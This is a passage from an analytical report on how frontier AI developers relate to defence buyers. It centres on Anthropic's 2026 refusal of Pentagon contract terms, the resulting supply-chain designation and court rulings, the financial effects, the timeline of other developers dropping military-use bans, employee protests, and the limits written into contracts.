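Even then, the Pentagon would be buying something less durable. Iridium's first satellites worked for about twenty years, whereas GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months. Keeping an old model running is fairly cheap, but keeping a developer at the frontier would mean paying for its research every year. The Pentagon might be content with last year's model, since classified systems change slowly, and it could then rescue a developer cheaply. But it would also have less reason to rescue any particular developer, because it can buy from several, whereas no other phone system could replace Iridium in 2000.

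The satellite image companies are probably the better guide to what happens when the state wants a company to limit access to its product rather than sell it to the state. AI developers in the United States have no standing equivalent of the satellite licence, but the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models briefly worked like one. OpenAI then agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6, much as Planet had agreed to withhold its pictures. Both companies could in principle have refused, but they knew what powers the government might use if they did.

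## What happened when a developer refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the contract terms the Pentagon wanted from its AI suppliers. President Trump and Hegseth responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and every defence contractor. If large compute bills make a developer need military sales or the state's goodwill, that need should be visible in what Anthropic conceded before it refused and what it lost by refusing. The fullest account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

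### What Anthropic had already accepted

Anthropic had been a willing supplier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company had supported the military on classified networks since June 2024, before any other frontier developer. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Axios reports that the military used Anthropic's models in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

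Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. Both limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

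In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful purposes" term. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them before refusing to drop the other two. Outsiders can't tell how much the wish for revenue influenced those concessions, but Anthropic would have had little reason to make them if it had no interest in the Pentagon as a customer.

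### The argument over who sets the limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the exception for lethal autonomous warfare by telling the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company defended the surveillance exception by arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. It also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected any mission.

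The weapons exception is an engineering judgement that may stop applying as models improve. The Pentagon's objection is strongest against the surveillance exception, which is a judgement about what the government should be allowed to do. The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders set the limits on military action, and that a supplier may not add its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

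Officials also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, swore that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes what was probably the same conversation and reports that Michael was outraged by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. An exception that requires a phone call would be no use with missiles minutes away, although a limit on lethal autonomous warfare probably would not cover shooting one down.

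The government's lawyers later also raised the issue of trust, arguing that Anthropic, which trains each new version of Claude, could secretly build its own moral views into the next one. Officials also resented Amodei for taking the dispute public. According to Axios, they thought he was appealing partly to engineers at rival companies, who might then turn against military work too.

The think tank AEI considers the Pentagon's underlying concerns legitimate but its process badly flawed. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put the new term into all AI contracts and, AEI notes, gave them 180 days to renegotiate. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after 53 days.

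The principle that officials decide how to fight is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason for a designation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The Pentagon's best reply is that its contractors also build Claude into the systems they sell to the Pentagon, so ending its own contract would not have removed the model. Axios thought a designation was arguably the best tool the Pentagon had for removing it.

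### From the ultimatum to the designation

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats contradict each other, since a company cannot easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

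Amodei refused on 26 February. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. It excluded the company from contracts for national security systems but did not restrict contractors' other business. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message that had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. He also offered to provide Claude to the military at nominal cost until it had a replacement.

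### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Congress defined the danger as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets an agency exclude a risky supplier, but challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

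| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Michael had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and argued instead that the company might sabotage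 a later version. But the Pentagon tests each version before approving it, and no official had recorded this concern before the dispute became public. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as the news site MeriTalk points out.

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. When it declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. Judge Karen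 Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

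For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling stops the agencies she found at fault from enforcing Trump's wider ban, and it blocks Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's executives expected to lose

In a sworn declaration in March, reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, wrote that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk if customers stopped using Claude in their Pentagon work but kept using it elsewhere. The July 2025 agreement could have paid only about $100 million a year, so most of the revenue at risk must come through other contracts, probably those of resellers and contractors. Rao's figure makes Dubach's estimate that governments supplied about 2% of Anthropic's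 revenue, or $280 million a year, look plausible.

The larger danger was that companies would avoid Anthropic altogether to protect their own government contracts. Rao thought defence contractors and similar customers might cut their spending on Claude by 50% to 100%, and that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) spoke of tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years.

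Rao, Anthropic's head of finance, also explained under oath how official hostility could limit the compute the company can afford. By March 2026 Anthropic had earned a little over $5 billion from customers in its whole history and raised more than $60 billion from investors. It paid for much of its compute through long-term financing, which suppliers offer only if they expect the company to pay. If investors lost confidence, money would cost more and Anthropic could afford less compute. Its models would then fall behind and customers would leave, which would frighten investors further. This is almost exactly the goodwill version of the claim.

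Anthropic was asking the court for emergency protection when Rao wrote this, so it had a strong incentive to present the danger as large. The government did not rebut the estimates, though, and there was some early damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another developer's model.

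The dispute also affected companies that had no part in it. Figma, which makes design software, told investors in May that it might lose government sales because the AI features it sells to agencies run on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A company in Figma's position has good reason to design its next product to work with interchangeable models, which would make it easier for every AI developer to lose customers.

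### What happened to sales and investment

These losses are hard to find in Anthropic's results. Its annualised revenue was $14 billion in mid-February. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* reported that it had passed $19 billion within weeks, and it reached $68 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. A $3 billion loss would be about 6% of that total, compared with nearly a sixth of a year's sales at the March pace of $19 billion.

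Some consumers rewarded the refusal. Quartz, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, while removals of ChatGPT jumped 295% in a day. New paid subscriptions also surged, but most of the revenue growth came from businesses. According to Quartz, the number of clients spending $1 million or more a year soon more than doubled from its February level.

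Investors also stayed, putting in $65 billion in May and buying about $81 billion of shares in November. The company's value rose from $380 billion in February to roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press.

However, Anthropic faced the full ban for only 27 days before Lin's injunction of 26 March. After that, its most serious remaining problem was the D.C. Circuit case, which affects only military work. When the government's lawyers cited the company's rising valuation as a sign that it had not been harmed, Lin replied that the injunction had restored the earlier situation. Nobody knows what Anthropic's revenue would have been if Hegseth's ban on contractors had been in force all year. One expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* said that barring it from companies that work with the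 Pentagon would be "a death blow". Anthropic survived because its sales were growing rapidly and a court acted within a month.

### Whether a weaker developer could have refused

Timing also helped Anthropic. It had raised $30 billion earlier in February, so it did not need new money during the 27 days. A developer in the middle of raising money might have lost investors or accepted the Pentagon's terms to keep them.

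Anthropic would have been far more exposed in 2024, when its revenue was $386 million. It probably had little defence revenue to lose then, but it depended even more on investors, who would have had no record of fast growth to reassure them.

OpenAI's losses leave it more exposed than Anthropic to nervous investors, but many of its customers are individuals with no government contracts to protect, so fewer of them would have a reason to leave if it refused the Pentagon's terms. A young developer without strong sales or cash would find it hardest to refuse, and none has openly tried.

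Another of Anthropic's choices suggests that revenue of this size did not decide its response to the Pentagon. The company says it gave up several hundred million dollars in sales by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, about as much as Rao thought was at risk from Pentagon work alone. But that decision fitted official US policy on China, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was willing to lose the government's goodwill.

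Anthropic kept seeking good relations with the government after its break with the Pentagon. It gave government partners access to its Mythos model and spent heavily on securing critical software, without charging national security customers. It has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme. Anthropic says it believes in this work, and that may well be true. But a developer also has reason to be generous to a government that can block its sales, and Anthropic had refused only two uses of its product.

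The dispute counts against the revenue version of the claim, because Anthropic gave up hundreds of millions of dollars and the loss barely affected it. It fits the goodwill version better, because the threat frightened Anthropic's finance chief and the company worked hard to repair the relationship, though it still kept its two limits.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In March, insiders cited by Axios thought Claude was far better for warfare than its rivals, which might need months to come close. By June the Pentagon said it had moved about two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An order in early March had allowed 180 days to remove Claude, so the Pentagon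 narrowly missed its own deadline.

Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had a strong motive to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the tools missing from GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

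Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind. Jain (2026) reports in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* that by May the Pentagon had signed agreements with Nvidia, SpaceX and others. The Pentagon was also adopting open-source models, which it can run without the developer's continuing consent.

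Having several suppliers strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position because it loses less when one leaves. If a model is worth 10 units a month to the Pentagon and a replacement takes six months to install, the Pentagon loses 60 units when the developer leaves. If a rival's model worth 9 units a month is already running on the same network, it loses only 1 unit a month, or 6 over the same period. In late 2025 the Pentagon was close to having no ready replacement for Claude, which may be why Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply it. If a developer objects today, the Pentagon is close to having a rival's model already in place.

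The Pentagon therefore has less reason to make concessions to keep any one developer, and its threat to exclude one is more believable because doing so would do it little harm. When one company refuses, the others also gain work. In *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, the technology consultancy TBR expects OpenAI to gain most in the long run as the natural substitute for Claude. It also sees Palantir's position strengthened. A developer that wants to keep its limits now needs its rivals to insist on the same ones.

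Each supplier now has a smaller share of an already small market, so it has less financial incentive to sell to the Pentagon. The Pentagon also has less reason to coerce a company it can easily replace, and a developer that dislikes the terms may be able to leave quietly.

A clear lead in capability can still restore a developer's bargaining power. After Anthropic announced Mythos for cyber defence in April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The NSA and NASA began using the model around the same time, while the government's lawyers were defending the designation. Michael called the model a national security moment but said in the same interview that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Building a model that the government cannot find elsewhere takes a great deal of compute, so heavy spending on compute can make a developer harder to cut off even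 though it also exposes the developer to official hostility.

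## Do the developers with the greatest need for capital turn to defence first?

Anthropic had plenty of cash when it refused the Pentagon, and one company's choice is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Comparing several developers gives a better test. If the need for money drives developers towards the military, those that depend on investors' money should have relaxed their limits on military use sooner and accepted broader terms than Google and Meta, which can pay for compute out of advertising revenue.

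### When the bans went

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the rewritten policy still told users not to harm others or develop weapons, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI first said that it wanted a clearer document, then added that it hoped to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, thought the change could open a lucrative market. OpenAI needed money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it, and its costs were still far above its revenue in 2025.

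Anthropic followed in June 2024 by writing exceptions into its contracts with selected government agencies. These let the agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for instance to get early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. Its revenue in 2024 was $386 million, so it needed investors' money as badly as OpenAI did.

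In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude, provided a human stayed involved. Axios' source attributed the change to improvements in the models. Anthropic's sales were growing very quickly by then, so its need for outside money was easing as it loosened its rules.

Meta's policy for its Llama model had forbidden military use, according to Deccan Herald. On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. TechRadar's *Meta wants to work with the US government* reported that the company's revenue in the previous quarter was $40.5 billion, up 19% from a year earlier. Because Llama was free to download, opening it to the Pentagon brought Meta little direct income.

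In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, explained why Meta was opening Llama to U.S. agencies and contractors. He argued that one open model would probably become a worldwide standard, as the Linux operating system had, and that it should be American rather than Chinese. Meta may also have found it awkward to forbid the American military to use a model that the Chinese military could use anyway. Reuters had just reported that China had built a model for possible military use on an older version of Llama, according to *Meta is making Llama accessible to U.S. agencies and contractors* (Bhaskar, 2024).

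Google, which had Alphabet's profits and did not need outside money, came last, on 4 February 2025. In 2018 it had promised not to develop AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI* replaced those promises with general principles, citing a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and saying that AI should support national security. Google also said it would consider whether a project needed specially developed technology or could use widely available products, which suggests that it expected to sell the military much the same products it sold everyone else.

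### Smaller developers in Canada and France

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses and governments, had a national security customer early. According to a Canadian government memo dated 1 October 2024, which Hemmadi (2025) obtained, the country's cyber intelligence agency had a contract for Cohere's technology. Cohere's annual recurring revenue was only $62 million at the end of that year, according to Sacra's *Cohere*.

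The Canadian government's contracts were also small. Hemmadi (2026) reported that Cohere's first publicly disclosed federal contract, for an assistant meant for all public servants, was worth C$339,000 for a year. That is about 0.1% of Cohere's 2025 recurring revenue of US$240 million. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, hoped it would be profitable by 2029, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*.

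Defence companies offer Cohere another route to sales. Canada requires companies that win its defence contracts to do business in the country worth as much as the contracts. BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push* reports that Thales Canada expected its partnership with Cohere to help it meet this requirement. Procurement law can therefore bring a developer defence business even when the ministry buys little AI. *Cohere to work with Saab on AI for military aircraft* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Cohere also agreed to develop tools for GlobalEye, a surveillance aircraft made by the Swedish company Saab.

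Canada's largest contribution was a commitment to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere shares, about 4,700 times the value of the licence for public servants (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The conditions, none of which concerns military work, require Cohere to stay in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional computing infrastructure in the country by 2030.

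Cohere must therefore commit more to compute than the government is investing. When a state pays for domestic computing capacity, it can increase a developer's fixed costs, and so the developer's need for customers or further support.

The investment reflects a wider movement for "sovereign AI", which Fortune (2026) describes as an effort by countries such as Canada, France and Japan to develop alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Cohere is therefore a weak example of a developer turning to defence to cover its costs, because Canada wanted a domestic AI company and could finance one without first making it a large military supplier.

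The French developer Mistral offers a similar comparison. In November 2024 Hays reported that agencies in the Pentagon were testing Mistral's models, among others. In February 2025 Mistral announced a partnership on defence AI with the German company Helsing. Its first large known agreement with a defence ministry was a framework deal with the French armed forces ministry. Army Recognition reported that the ministry gave notice of the three-year deal on 16 December 2025. The deal also covers public bodies under the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to the Reuters report *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (The Star, 2026).

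Mistral's commercial sales were already growing rapidly. Its annualised revenue rose from $20 million to more than $400 million in a year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, and its customers included the bank HSBC and the chip-equipment maker ASML. But the company also plans to have one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a facility of that size costs around $38 billion, while Mistral's revenue target for 2026 is €1 billion, according to VentureBeat.

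Defence has not been a dependable source of money for Mistral's projects. In October 2026 France failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a military command programme involving Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) explains that the project was considered too French for the time being.

### What is known about China

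Public evidence about Chinese developers is much thinner. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which it accused of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed the decision. The accusation came from a rival government and does not show what the company sold, to whom or on what terms.

The Llama episode shows why contracts may be a poor guide to military use. A military can adapt a freely available model without the developer's agreement and without paying for it. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so the Chinese military could use them without any payment appearing in the companies' accounts.

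### The order in which developers moved

The table gives each developer's first known defence or intelligence work, which is not always the same as the first change in its published policy.

| Developer | Commercial income | First known defence or intelligence work | Published change on military use | Terms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Very strong; Alphabet made about $132 billion in profit in 2025 | Project Maven, by 2018 | February 2025 | Any lawful government purpose on classified networks, April 2026 |
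| OpenAI | Large but far below costs; 38 cents for each dollar spent in 2025 | Cybersecurity tools with DARPA, planned by January 2024 | January 2024 | Any lawful purpose on classified networks, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Weak in 2024; nearly covered its costs in 2026 | June 2024 | June 2024, with wider uses planned in October 2025 | Most military uses, but refused two |
| Cohere | $62 million of recurring revenue in late 2024 | Intelligence contract, by October 2024 | None known | Known only from a government memo |
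| Meta | Very strong; $40.5 billion of revenue in one quarter of 2024 | Llama opened to defence agencies, November 2024 | November 2024 | Free use, as an exception to its ban |
| Mistral | About $20 million a year in early 2025, over $400 million a year later | Partnership with the defence company Helsing, February 2025 | None known | French framework agreement, December 2025: three years, for the armed forces and linked public bodies |
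| xAI | Relied on investors until it joined SpaceX in 2026 | Pentagon agreement, July 2025 | None known | Any lawful purpose on classified networks, 2026 |

Four of these developers loosened a published restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic, which needed investors' money, did so before Meta and Google, which did not, as the capital explanation predicts. But there are six ways to choose which two of four companies go first, so chance would produce this result one time in six.

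Adding the other three developers weakens the pattern. Pairing each of the five that needed outside money with Google and with Meta gives ten pairs. If each developer's move is dated from when it changed its published ban, or from its first known defence work if it had no ban to change, the needier company moved first in six pairs, compared with an average of five by chance. If every developer's move is dated from its first known defence work, the needier company moved first in only three pairs, because Google had worked on Maven years before any of the others sold to the military.

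The comparison is weaker than even these numbers suggest. Cohere's contract may be older than the memo that mentions it. xAI and Mistral were founded only in 2023, so they could hardly have been early. The developers also watch one another, and each company that drops a ban makes it easier for the next to do the same. Seven companies are enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as that only developers short of money sell to the military, but they can't show how much compute bills add to a developer's interest in military sales.

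### A rich company that signed anyway

Google's defence business has grown in stages. It won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract in December 2022, while its promise not to build weapons was still in force, according to The Next Web. Gemini powered the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform from December 2025, and in April 2026 Google agreed to supply Gemini to classified networks. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that the deal gave Google no veto over how the Pentagon used the model.

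A need for revenue cannot explain Google's interest in defence work. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement is worth at most $200 million, which Alphabet makes in profit in about 13 hours at its 2025 rate. But a rich company can still want more sales, and Google is trying to expand its cloud business. Like any owner of data centres, it gains from customers who use them steadily.

Compute costs might still have influenced Google indirectly. It accepted the classified terms after OpenAI and xAI had done so (Fortune, 2026). If those two accepted them because they needed the government's goodwill, they made it harder for Google to insist on limits, since the Pentagon already had other suppliers. Nobody knows whether Google would have refused if OpenAI had. But Google turned to defence early and accepted terms similar to those accepted by developers with a greater need for capital, which is strong evidence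 against the revenue version of the claim.

Anthropic's history fits the capital explanation less well than the timing suggests. It started selling to the government when it was poor and refused the Pentagon when it was rich, but the Pentagon's demands had also changed. In 2024 Anthropic could have an intelligence customer and keep its ban on weapons, whereas by early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on terms without such limits. Anthropic had also turned down weapons work when it was poorest, so its later refusal did not depend entirely on its new wealth.

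### Other reasons to turn to defence

Meta cited rivalry with China in its explanation, and Google did so less directly. The rivalry probably mattered to Meta, which had no fee to gain. However, OpenAI's explanations in January 2024 concerned clarity and cybersecurity. The rivalry was also already well established in 2018, when Google gave up Maven, so it cannot by itself explain the change six or seven years later.

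Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits the timing better. Bego says the invasion was a major factor in renewed interest in defence technology, because the war showed how useful cheap commercial products could be in battle. It also meant that European companies faced a threat nearby. When reporters asked Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, about Pope Leo's criticism of AI in warfare in May 2026, he replied that Europe's adversaries were already using it.

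Mensch may well believe this, as Clegg may have believed in American open models. But executives have every reason to describe profitable work as a duty, and their stated principles have changed quickly. When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Altman once said that there were things he would "never do with the Department of Defense", according to Hays, and OpenAI later dropped the restriction. Anthropic's two limits are better evidence of conviction than any company's statement in favour of defence work, because convictions are easier to identify when acting on them costs money.

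Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain the first changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made theirs before the November 2024 election, although Meta could have been preparing for either result. Google changed its principles afterwards, and Fortune (2025) noted that the new ones appeared a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the inauguration. The new administration may therefore have influenced the timing, but Google had been expanding its military sales for years.

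Direct state pressure also came too late to explain the changes of 2024. Two months before OpenAI dropped its ban, Kathleen Hicks, President Biden's deputy defence secretary, said that most commercial AI tools were not mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Pentagon was interested but hesitant, while OpenAI was already pursuing work with DARPA. Hegseth did not order officials to put the "all lawful purposes" term into every AI contract until two years later. Pressure is therefore a good explanation of the terms that developers accepted in 2026, but not of why they began defence work.

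Investors had become more interested in defence earlier. A venture capitalist told Hays that the turning point was an essay on "American Dynamism" published around 2022 by Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley investment firm. The essay presented defence technology as work in the national interest. Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from January to October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024.

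The essay appeared in time to influence the policy changes, but most of the money came later. The sum is also small by the standards of frontier AI, since Anthropic raised almost four times as much in a single round in February 2026. Frontier developers did not need to call themselves defence companies to attract investors. The fashion for defence more likely helped by making military work respectable among the people who funded and ran the AI companies.

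A developer's cloud supplier may have mattered more than its need for capital. The Intercept quotes two critics, Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft was a major defence contractor and resold OpenAI's software, so a ban on military use limited what Microsoft could offer some of its largest customers. Anthropic likewise reached its first intelligence customers through a marketplace run by Amazon, which invested in Anthropic and supplied its compute.

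This suggests a narrower link between compute and defence than the one based on revenue. A developer that needs a lot of compute has to work with a large cloud company, and the largest American ones already sell to the Pentagon. The supplier gives the developer a reason to drop the ban and a secure system for selling the model. But there is no public evidence that Microsoft asked OpenAI to change its policy, and Google, which runs its own cloud, did not need a supplier's encouragement.

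### Staff who objected

Inside the companies, employees have been the main opponents of defence work. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google did not renew the contract and adopted its principles against weapons (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon revived the protests in February 2026. More than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt the same two limits as Anthropic, according to The Decoder. A separate open letter urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. It had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on it, and nearly 900 by 10 March. Almost 400 of the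 first 450 came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI is far smaller, so its smaller share doesn't show that its staff cared less. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported similar campaigns by workers at Amazon and Microsoft.

Employees of the two companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement.

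Google's staff tried again in April, when more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse the classified contract, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their strongest argument was that Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it would have to trust the Pentagon not to misuse the model, as The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains. News that Google had signed the deal came within about a day. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military.

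Current and former employees told Fortune that they had lost much of the influence they had in 2018. Lay-offs since the pandemic are one reason. Another is that Google had gradually removed the obstacles to defence work. By 2026 its principles no longer mentioned weapons and the Pentagon was already a customer, so staff were opposing an extension of existing work.

Rising compute costs may also have weakened employees' influence. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent almost three times as much on compute and infrastructure as on its staff. A company whose main expense is machines may worry more about paying for them than about losing some of its employees. But the few researchers who can improve a frontier model are very hard to replace, and a rival would hire them at once. A joint threat to leave by the people who train a company's models would test their influence in a way that a petition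 signed by hundreds of people across a huge company doesn't, but no such threat became public at Google or OpenAI.

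## What do defence buyers ask of a model's limits?

The Google employees who petitioned Pichai wanted the company to stay off classified networks. Once a developer agrees to work on them, the argument is about what the model may do there and who can stop it from doing anything else. Limits on use can be written into the contract, trained into the model, or enforced by filters and people overseeing the model.

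The three kinds of limit fail in different ways. A contractual limit works only if somebody notices a breach and is willing to act on it. Trained behaviour stays with the model, even on networks the developer cannot see, but the model has little information beyond the wording of a request. A developer can change its filters overnight, but only on systems it runs.

### What the contract allows

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave this as the reason for putting "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. The wording varies ("all lawful purposes", "any lawful government purpose"), but the effect is much the same. A use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general (Defense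 One, 2026).

A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the term moves responsibility for managing risk from the developer to the government. It also criticises Hegseth for treating testing and approval as “blockers” that a new board can waive. A developer that gives up its own limits therefore relies on government checks, some of which the board can waive.

OpenAI accepted the term on 27 February, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement the next day, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), listed three uses it rules out: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI said it had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

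OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than its list. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...", so it does not restrict that use where no rule requires human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap, because it covers only decisions that already need a person's approval under those rules.

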